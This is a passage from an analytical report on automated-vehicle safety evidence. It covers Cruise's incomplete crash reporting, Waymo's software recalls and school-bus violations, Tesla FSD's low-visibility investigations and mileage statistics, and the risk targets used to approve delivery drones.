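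Regulators could have challenged that decision only if they understood what had happened. In Cruise's first report, the crash looked like a hit-and-run in which a second car could not stop in time. The report left out anything that would have led a reader to question the software's behaviour after the impact. When the California DMV suspended Cruise, it said the omission hindered its ability to evaluate the cars' safety. Other companies whose cars pull over after a crash also needed the missing detail to check for the same weakness.

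The omission also casts doubt on Cruise's descriptions of other crashes, and NHTSA says the company later added detail to four other reports. If an operator has left out the worst part of one crash, a reviewer has reason to doubt every claim in its safety case that depends on its incident reports.

Publishing the two investigations helped, but Stanford CIS (2024) criticised the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis. It also objected to Cruise's talk of restoring trust, because being trusted is different from being trustworthy.

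### Penalties and the end of the service

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October 2023 (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The company could still test in California with safety drivers. Two days later it paused driverless operations everywhere.

The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. The CPUC imposed its maximum fine of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million, and the criminal case cost it another $500,000. Cruise also paid the pedestrian $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

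NHTSA's other conditions were more useful for judging safety. For at least two years, Cruise had to report its mileage, its fleet size, whether its cars were driverless, and any software updates likely to affect their driving. Other operators don't have to disclose their mileage.

Vogt resigned, Cruise dismissed nine executives, and in December 2023 the company cut 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise resumed supervised driving on 14 May 2024, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024). In December 2024, before Cruise had restarted its driverless service, General Motors announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business and shift the work to driver assistance for its own cars.

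## Waymo's recalls and investigations, 2024 to 2026

Between February 2024 and July 2026, Waymo filed at least six recalls of its automated driving system. The earliest covered 444 cars and the latest 3,871. Several concern dangerous behaviour that injured nobody, so they show weaknesses that don't appear in the company's crash rates.

### How a defect investigation works

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for safety defects in automated driving systems after companies put them on the road. The agency does not approve the systems beforehand. An investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, prompted by crash reports, complaints or news stories, and the office can demand data, documents and video. In a letter titled *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo that the penalty for not answering was up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum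 of about $139 million.

Investigators can move on to a deeper engineering analysis and then ask for a recall, though manufacturers often file one before that. If the remedy appears not to have worked, the office can open a recall query, which may lead it to demand another recall. The NTSB investigates separately and can only make recommendations.

Waymo owns its cars and updates them itself, so nobody has to bring a car to a workshop for a recall. The company had usually finished the update before it filed the recall.

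| Filed | Defect | Cars | When the fix reached all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mispredicts a badly towed vehicle | 444 | 12 January 2024 |
| June 2024 | Hits a utility pole | 672 | 6 June 2024 |
| May 2025 | Hits gates and chains | 1,212 | 26 December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Drives past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Enters flooded roads | 3,791 | Interim limits only, 20 April 2026 |
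| July 2026 | Enters freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 29 June 2026 |

Waymo describes each defect and remedy in its filings but includes no test results, so outsiders have to judge the remedies mostly by what happened after they were introduced.

### A towed pickup, a pole and some gates

In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo hit the same pickup, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

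A pickup was being towed backwards with its trailing front wheels turned, so it stayed at an angle instead of following in line behind the tow truck. Waymo's software detected the pickup but mispredicted its motion. Nearly every vehicle on the road travels roughly in the direction it points, and prediction software that relies on this will fail when one doesn't.

Waymo called the configuration "exceptionally rare", which is probably true of any single trip. But this was a common-cause failure, and once one Waymo had encountered the pickup, others nearby were likely to encounter it too. An operator could reduce this risk by warning nearby cars as soon as one hits something. Waymo began installing an update nine days after the collisions. If no similar collisions have happened since, that would be weak evidence that the update works, because such a rare configuration might not have come up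 again.

In May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph, a speed reported by The Robot Report. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists two main causes. First, the perception software had given the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. Such a score can help a car drive over a plastic bag without braking. Second, the map lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface. A hard edge would have kept the car away regardless of the score.

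Waymo corrected both the software and the map. The map correction is easier to verify because staff can check each pole, but it protects cars only from mapped poles. For unmapped poles, safety depends on the software's damage score. Waymo calls the software update "fully-validated" and began installing it eight days after the crash.

The recall over gates and chains took much longer. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions since December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the barriers or responded to them, so the fault could lie in perception, planning or both. Waymo installed the final update between 7 November and 26 December, but does not say whether the car in the last collision already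 had it.

This remedy has the best evidence of the three. The nine later collisions took place over about nine months, roughly one a month. Waymo lists none between the end of December and 1 May 2025, when it decided on the recall. If there really were none, that is about four fewer than the earlier rate would predict, and chance alone would produce such a gap only about 2% of the time. Waymo says only that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions.

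### Floods and construction zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Its perception had worked, but it responded wrongly to what it detected. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away.

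On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, but it did not yet correct the driving software. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report. Narrowing the operating domain is a sensible stopgap, but it depends on predicting where water will collect, and a car that meets an unexpected flood still has the original defect.

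The construction-zone recall came after an earlier mitigation failed. In April 2026 six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars recognise and respond to closures better. On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's copy of the recall filing, the software may have prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

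The cars in Phoenix had missed signs on a ramp, and those in the Bay Area drove through cones beside their lane. A fix can work for every recorded incident and still leave the broader defect in place. To prevent that, engineers have to state the claim broadly ("the car recognises a closed lane however the crew has marked it") and test it on layouts that were not used to develop the fix.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. The update improves recognition, gives construction zones priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help. It filed the recall a week after freeway driving resumed, too soon for the filing to show whether the remedy worked.

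### Why the cars drove past school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October after a media report. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

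By late November, the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, had documented 19 violations in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. In one, a Waymo passed the bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car and while the student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Atlanta schools recorded six violations.

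Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove off to clear the way.

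The feature had been in earlier software without causing this behaviour, and became dangerous when the predictions it used changed. Prediction is usually learned, but Waymo does not say whether the feature is learned or hand-written. Testing the new predictions alone might well have shown an improvement. To catch the fault, engineers would have had to test the whole car with the new release at stopped school buses.

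Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, they undermine safety arguments based on mileage. By Waymo's account they were new, because the August release introduced the fault after the fleet had driven a hundred million miles.

### The fix and the violations that followed

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. A week later Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had a fix and planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after a review that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, all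 before the fix was complete, and reported no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin district counted five violations in November after Waymo had told it about the update. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the new software. That cannot explain a violation on 1 December, which the district cited as evidence that the changes had not solved the problem, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

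The district then lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The test could not show how the cars would behave in traffic, though it may have been useful for collecting images of bus lights. A district official told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. By early January 2026 the district had counted about two dozen violations in total, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

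NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the best documented later violation, which had a different cause from the one in the recall. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

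In this case the software stopped the car and sent a sensible query to a human agent, who answered it incorrectly. The NTSB has not established why. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the scene or answered too quickly. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, which might have made it look as if traffic was allowed to pass.

The recall remedy could not have prevented this, because it only changed how the software ranks two reasons for moving or staying still. A safety case that relies on remote staff needs a claim that their answers are accurate enough, supported by measured error rates for each kind of question. Waymo could also make a wrong answer less dangerous. If a car detects possible active signals, it could stay where it is until a second agent confirms the first agent's answer or the bus moves off, since waiting a little too long does very little harm.

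### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, nearly three quarters of the company's fleet according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

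Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. Without that total, the word "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, whereas the period since then includes some 36 weeks of school. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by over 60%.

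Even so, the public counts probably miss many incidents. If NHTSA counted the 19 in the Austin district's November letter, it must also have found at least about 19 later ones. The district had reported only about five more by early January, so the rest must have come later, from other cities or from Waymo's own records.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is mildly encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer. Police can also issue a citation only if a camera or a witness catches the car, so a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

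It is also possible that the remedy removed the fault described in the recall and that the later incidents had other causes, such as wrong answers from remote staff. Waymo could then truthfully say that its fix worked, while children at bus stops faced much the same danger. A remedy for this recall should therefore count as successful only if the cars stay stopped for school buses, whatever might otherwise cause them to move.

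### What crash statistics leave out

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo responded to parents' complaints by saying its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have. The figure may be correct, but the school bus violations could not have affected it, because no car hit anyone.

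If one illegal pass in 5,000 injured a child, a fleet that illegally passed 50 buses would have a 1% chance of injuring a child. Its crash record would almost certainly look the same as if it had stopped every time. The danger would show up in the statistics only after the fleet had grown many times larger or a child had been hurt.

Waymo says its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as human drivers do. Settling the question would require calculating violations per encounter with a school bus.

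The total number of school bus encounters should include only those in which the law required the car to stop. Waymo told Carrier Management (2026) that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", but that figure may include encounters with moving buses. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

Most of the early reports of violations came from Austin, largely because its buses have cameras, so citations are not enough to count violations across cities. Waymo's own logs cover every city, but if the software fails to recognise a bus's signals, it may not log the encounter. Counting the violations therefore requires comparing the logs with recordings from bus cameras.

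The same cameras can show what share of human drivers fail to stop at the same places. That share may be high. In the incident on 12 January, five human drivers passed the bus, as did the Waymo.

Breaking down the results by software version would show whether an update had worked. It would also help to separate remote staff's errors from the software's, and cases with a child in the road from other cases.

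This measure could be estimated quickly, unlike a death rate. If the fleet met 3,000 stopped buses a week, ten weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the cars fail to stop less than once in 10,000 encounters. The true level of confidence would be somewhat lower, because repeated encounters with the same bus at the same corner are not independent tests.

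A reader replying to Koopman's article asked whether a weakness in rare situations is acceptable if automated cars save many lives overall. Society did not have to accept this weakness to get that benefit, because Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses and still run most of its service. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Pausing for more than eight hours a day would have been costly, but Koopman suggests cheaper options, such as using safety drivers or the apps that track school buses.

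The district's assistant police chief told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". Koopman puts the share of Austin drivers who reoffend at 2%. A ticket for one Waymo doesn't change the others unless the company changes the software they share. Shared software also gives Waymo an advantage over human drivers, because one correct fix can improve every car within days.

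### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. She had got out of a car waiting in a queue and run across the street from between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost at once. She had minor injuries.

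Waymo estimated from its own modelling that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, more than double the speed at which its car hit her, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School, Prompting Federal Safety* (2026). That driver fits the description of NIEON, the simulated attentive driver from Waymo's collision-avoidance tests.

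The claim itself is plausible. If the Waymo hit her at just under 7 mph, and both it and the model driver braked at about 8 m/s², the Waymo started braking about a quarter of a second earlier, which a computer can easily do.

But the comparison assumes the human driver had the Waymo's speed and position, so it measures only who brakes sooner. A careful person might have driven more slowly past a school with children nearby and cars stopped along the road. By a rough calculation from the same figures, a driver approaching at 12 mph with the model's reaction time would have stopped before reaching the girl. This assumes that she came into view at the same distance and that the driver took at least 0.3 seconds to react, as any human would.

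NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an evaluation of whether the car showed appropriate caution near the school, including whether it kept to the speed limit. The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. At 17 mph a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) concludes that the Waymo was probably speeding in the 15 mph zone moments earlier. It could instead have sped up after leaving that zone, and the car's data should show whether it did.

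NHTSA is also examining what the car did after the impact. The Waymo stayed in its lane while a remote agent called the emergency services. It moved to the kerb only later, when the agent directed it to. Cruise's car had pulled over by itself almost immediately.

The NTSB's preliminary report, published in March 2026, gives no probable cause for the crash. Koopman expects the agency's final report on the school buses to take 12 to 24 months, and an investigation of the Santa Monica crash could take as long.

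## Tesla: camera-based driving and its mileage statistics

Tesla sells car owners Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that steers, brakes and changes lanes on highways and city streets. The driver has to supervise it, so Tesla's safety figures describe software and a human working together. The company also runs a small taxi service in which the software drives alone.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing in support of European approval, describes a car with eight cameras and a neural network that has learned to imitate good human driving. The design is "end-to-end", meaning the network turns camera images into a path for the car without having to pass a list of objects to separate prediction and planning software.

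*特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026 and was available in nine EU countries. Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million km (2 million miles) without a driver. On 3 September Tesla began using the Cybercab, its purpose-built taxi, in Austin. NHTSA has sent the company 21 demands about how it certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招* (郭, 2026) reports that Tesla expects to offer unsupervised driving to some car owners around the middle of 2027.

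### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 investigators had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes they reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

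The fatal crash happened in November 2023, when a Tesla using FSD hit a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and began working on an update the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Just Auto reports that the agency is looking at six more crashes.

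NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a long list of further questions, with answers due by 12 August.

Tesla's cars had missed large objects before. In 2016 and 2019, two drivers in Florida died when their Teslas, using the older Autopilot system, drove under lorry trailers that were crossing the road. After the first crash, Tesla said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Both cars had radar as well as cameras, but a second sensor helps only if the software acts on its data. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021.

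In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations such as running red lights. It was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

### Why a camera system may not notice that it cannot see

Ordinary software can easily detect a broken camera because it sends no image, but a camera in fog or facing a low sun still sends an image with less information in it. Fog hides distant objects first, so the road nearby can look sharp while a stopped lorry further on is invisible. An image that shows no lorry may therefore mean that the road is empty or that the lorry is hidden. Radar could distinguish the two cases by detecting an object that the cameras don't show.

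Without radar, the software has to judge visibility from the same camera images it uses to drive. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks about the training data and thresholds of two versions of Tesla's "vision failsafe", so this monitor is apparently learned too. Tesla has to set the threshold at which it raises an alert. Suppose, with invented figures, that visibility is dangerously poor in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving. A sensitive setting catches 95 of those minutes but gives about 1,000 false alerts. A stricter setting reduces the false alerts to 100 but catches only 70 of the dangerous minutes. NHTSA asked Tesla for these counts from its own system, and for any trade-offs it observed when it reduced false braking in poor visibility.

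Tesla also changed the alert itself in 2024, turning the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removing the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. Learned perception missed the hazard and a learned monitor missed the poor visibility or recognised it late, which left as the last safeguard a driver who may not have known they needed to act. Tesla's manual warns that low visibility can "significantly degrade performance", but NHTSA also quotes a post in which Elon Musk, the chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

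Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the problem of glare. If this means using the camera sensor's raw readings, it could recover detail that image processing discards, but not light that fog or dust scatters before it reaches the lens. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know which cars had the technique. Tesla submitted to the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the company's understanding of what cameras alone can do.

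### What the mileage figures compare

In February 2026 Tesla reported 830 major collisions over roughly 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Whether that rate is good depends on which collision rate it is compared with.

**Vehicle age.** Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, examined an earlier data release, in which cars using FSD drove 8.9 million highway miles per major collision, almost six times the 1.5 million for the average American vehicle. But the average American vehicle is more than 12 years old and often lacks automatic emergency braking. Human-driven Teslas with modern safety features drove 5 million miles per major collision, which reduces the ratio to 1.8.

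Highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and people use FSD disproportionately on highways. Tesla's European filing gives enough data for January to October 2025 to correct for this. The figures for manual driving are for Teslas with active safety features.

| Road type | Share of miles: FSD / manual | Million miles per major collision: FSD / manual | Reduction in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
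| Highways | 63% / 46% | 8.5 / 4.7 | 45% |
| Arterial roads | 11% / 10% | 6.9 / 2.2 | 69% |
| Main urban streets | 22% / 33% | 2.6 / 1.3 | 50% |
| Local streets | 4% / 11% | 1.7 / 1.0 | 40% |
| All | 100% / 100% | 5.0 / 2.0 | 61% |

On the roads where people used FSD, manual drivers would have had about 752 major collisions, and the FSD cars had 382. This 49% reduction is smaller than the 61% in the bottom row. Compared with old Teslas that lack active safety features, the reduction after the same correction is 79%. The 49% figure is consistent with a July 2026 statement by Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, reported in Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, that FSD doubles the miles between collisions.

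Adjusting for road type corrects for only some of the differences between FSD and manual driving. Tesla acknowledges in the filing that it cannot control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the scene, and that its results are not causal estimates. If drivers switch FSD off when the sun is low, for example, those difficult miles count as manual driving.

Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or similar restraint deploys, and as minor if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 60 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h from the impact. Unless a restraint deployed, neither count would include this collision, even if the pedestrian died. The crash that killed a pedestrian in 2023 may be of this kind.

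Tesla's estimate for the average American vehicle, in contrast, includes vehicles in any crash in which a car was towed, even if no airbag inflated. Koopman points out that this makes FSD look better. He also objects that a wrecked car may be unable to send its data, and that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, while the federal reporting order uses 30 seconds.

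Tesla replies that the most direct comparison is within its own fleet, where the same equipment records every collision. It calls the improvement there "clear and undeniable", says the comparison with the national average reinforces it, and notes that the national figures miss unreported crashes. The comparison within the fleet is better than the national one, and the road-by-road data resolve some of Koopman's objections, but they do not resolve his point about easy miles or show what the supervising driver contributes.

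### Why a supervised mile is not a driverless mile

When a driver takes over and avoids a crash, the crash never enters Tesla's statistics. The recorded rate is

recorded crash rate = software's rate alone × (1 − share of crashes the driver prevents).

Tesla publishes the left-hand side. The software's own rate depends on a share that nobody outside the company can measure:

| Share of major collisions the driver prevents | Miles per major collision, software alone | Rate compared with manual driving |
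|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 million | Half |
| 49% | 2.5 million | The same |
| 90% | 500,000 | 5 times as high |
| 99% | 50,000 | 51 times as high |

Manual drivers would have had 370 more major collisions than the FSD cars did over 1.9 billion miles, or one extra collision every 5.2 million miles. If supervising drivers prevented major collisions more often than that, the software alone would have been more dangerous than a human driver. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with FSD, that rate equals one prevented collision in about 430 years. A driver who has never had to prevent a crash therefore has almost no evidence about whether the software could drive alone.

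Tesla tested its software on difficult routes in six European cities, and a test failed if the safety driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or legal. The software passed 99% of more than 230,000 tests, but there were 2,267 failures in about 22,900 km, roughly one every 10 km. One takeover may count as several failures, and Tesla reports no safety-critical events, so many takeovers probably prevented nothing worse than driving in a bus lane. Ordinary driving might need a takeover only a hundredth as often, about once every 630 miles. Even then, the software on its own would be more dangerous than manual drivers if one takeover in 8,000 prevented a major collision.

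Tesla's best reply is that collision rates fell between 2024 and 2025 while, it says, drivers took over less often. On main urban streets, the rate of major collisions fell by 43%, too much to be chance. The software probably did improve, but the falling rate does not show how many crashes drivers prevent.

Tesla also reports 74% to 84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD than with manual driving, which it treats as evidence of fewer near misses. Emergency braking also relies on the cameras, so if they miss a vehicle in glare, the braking may not activate and the near miss may not appear in the data.

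### The robotaxi record

The robotaxis have no driver to correct the software's mistakes, so their miles are much better evidence of its safety, but there is only one driverless mile for about every 6,000 supervised miles driven by Tesla owners. At Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.4 serious crashes in the robotaxis' 2 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 66% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

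Injury crashes could already be informative, because at the benchmark rate for Austin, human drivers would have had six or seven over 2 million miles. To make a fair comparison, outsiders need to know when and where each robotaxi crash happened, whether a person was supervising, and what the car did. Koopman writes that Tesla redacts relevant data from its federal crash reports to a greater degree than any other company. Without descriptions of the crashes, outsiders can't distinguish a robotaxi that another driver hit at a red light from one that ran into a cyclist, nor can they apply the IIHS method, which relies on those descriptions. Dividing the raw number of reports by 2 million miles would therefore not give a fair crash rate, whether the result looked good or bad.

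### The safety case Tesla filed

Tesla has filed an argument for supervised FSD in which it says that five studies establish "the overall safety case". To sell the system in Europe, it needed exemptions from driver-assistance rules, for example to let the car start a manoeuvre without asking for the driver's hands on the wheel. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, took part in a months-long check of the collision data, which covered duplicates and whether FSD was active. The check makes errors in the counts less likely but does not show what the counts prove about safety.

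The filing is organised by exemption. It gives evidence for letting the car change lanes by itself, but the public version contains no evidence-backed claim that the car recognises when it cannot see. Some of the evidence is also weaker than it sounds. Tesla's engineers drove about a million miles in Europe with no collision that the company attributes to FSD. European Tesla owners driving manually would have had about one collision, major or minor, over the same distance on the same roads, so a fleet that was no safer would still have a 35% chance of a clean record. Later data from European customers also show an improvement over manual driving, but EVwire reports that it fell from 5.2 times over the first 65 million km to 4.1 times over 102 million km. If the manual rate stayed the same, the improvement over the newest 37 million km was only about three times.

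Tesla argues in its filing that driver monitoring, warnings and education are part of FSD's design, and that judging the system only on its manoeuvres would be "a fundamental mischaracterization". This is reasonable for a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise, but the same argument cannot support a robotaxi, which has no supervising driver. The robotaxi needs its own safety case, starting from what the software does when nobody corrects it.

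### Arguing for an end-to-end driver

In the pedestrian example at the start, the maker supported its claim with separate evidence for perception, prediction and planning. An end-to-end network isn't divided into those parts. Tesla describes avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules as "natural emergent properties" of learning from people, so there may be no pedestrian detector whose misses engineers can count.

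Engineers can add outputs that report which objects the network has found, to help investigate crashes. But the network may choose its path without using those outputs, so it could label a pedestrian correctly and still drive on. The maker would have to show, for instance by removing pedestrians from recorded images, that the planned path changes when it should.

Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from tests of the whole car:

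| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The car yields to pedestrians | Track tests and simulations, with results by clothing, light and distance |
| The car recognises that it cannot see far enough, and slows down by itself | Recordings in glare, fog and dust, with missed alerts, false alerts and warning times |
| The software alone would have avoided the crashes that drivers prevented | Simulations of what would have happened after each takeover without the driver |
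| A new version is no worse than the last | The full set of tests again after each retraining |
| A condition that blinds the cameras does not disable every safeguard | A backup with another type of sensor, or proof that the car can stop safely without one |

Simulations are harder to build for an end-to-end network than for a conventional design. Engineers can test conventional planning software with a list of simulated objects, but an end-to-end network needs realistic images from all eight cameras, including the glare and fog that cause trouble.

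The design has one safety advantage over Uber's, whose prediction software lost the pedestrian's speed whenever perception changed her label. A network that never passes labels between teams' software cannot fail that way, though it may fail in other ways that are harder to find by reading the design.

Tesla is unusually well placed to supply the evidence about takeovers because its owners make so many of them. If it simulated what would have happened in a random sample of takeovers had the driver not intervened, and published how many ended in a crash, outsiders could estimate how often the software would crash on its own. 郭 reports that Tesla executives say the first 90% of automated driving is relatively easy and that competitors will need years to handle the rare cases. The simulations would show how well Tesla's own software handles those cases.

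## Flight hours and risk classes: how drone operations are approved

A delivery drone carries nobody, so everyone it could kill is either on the ground or in another aircraft. A car with a fault can usually stop at the side of the road, but a drone that loses power comes down on whatever is below. The danger depends mainly on the drone's weight, its speed and the number of people underneath, so a fault that is tolerable over farmland may be unacceptable over a city centre. Regulators therefore assess where a drone will fly as well as the drone itself, and they accept weaker evidence where few people are at risk.

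### From a target to a failure rate

The European target in EASA (2025) is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The agency chose it so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than manned aviation does. For a drone flying at 45 mph, that limit equals 2.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the death rate on American roads, although the road figure includes people inside the vehicles.

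Engineers split the target into three factors:

deaths per flight hour = losses of control per hour × people hit per loss × chance that a hit kills.

One example is the M2, a delivery drone made by the American company Matternet. It weighs up to 29 pounds (13 kg), measures about 1.3 metres across and cruises at up to 45 mph, according to a 2020 Federal Register notice by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At that speed it has as much energy as the same weight after falling about 20 metres.

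As an example with invented figures, suppose the drone flies over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre and sweeps across 50 square metres of ground as it crashes. On average, 0.1 people are in that area. If nine in ten of them are under roofs that would stop the drone, it hits an average of 0.01 people per crash. If a parachute slows it so that only one hit in ten is fatal, each loss of control causes an average of 0.001 deaths. The drone can lose control once every 1,000 hours and still meet the target. Without the roofs and the parachute, and if every hit were fatal, it could lose control only once every 100,000 hours.

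This split makes the evidence much easier to collect, because testers can count losses of control instead of waiting for deaths. But the other two factors also need evidence. The parachute, for instance, has to work in the same emergency that brings the drone down. In May 2019 an M2 lost control over Zurich, its parachute line was severed, and the drone fell near a group of young children.

### SORA on one delivery drone

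Many regulators outside the United States use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), version 2.5, sorts operations into six levels of assurance, SAIL I to SAIL VI, and the operator has to prove more at each higher level.

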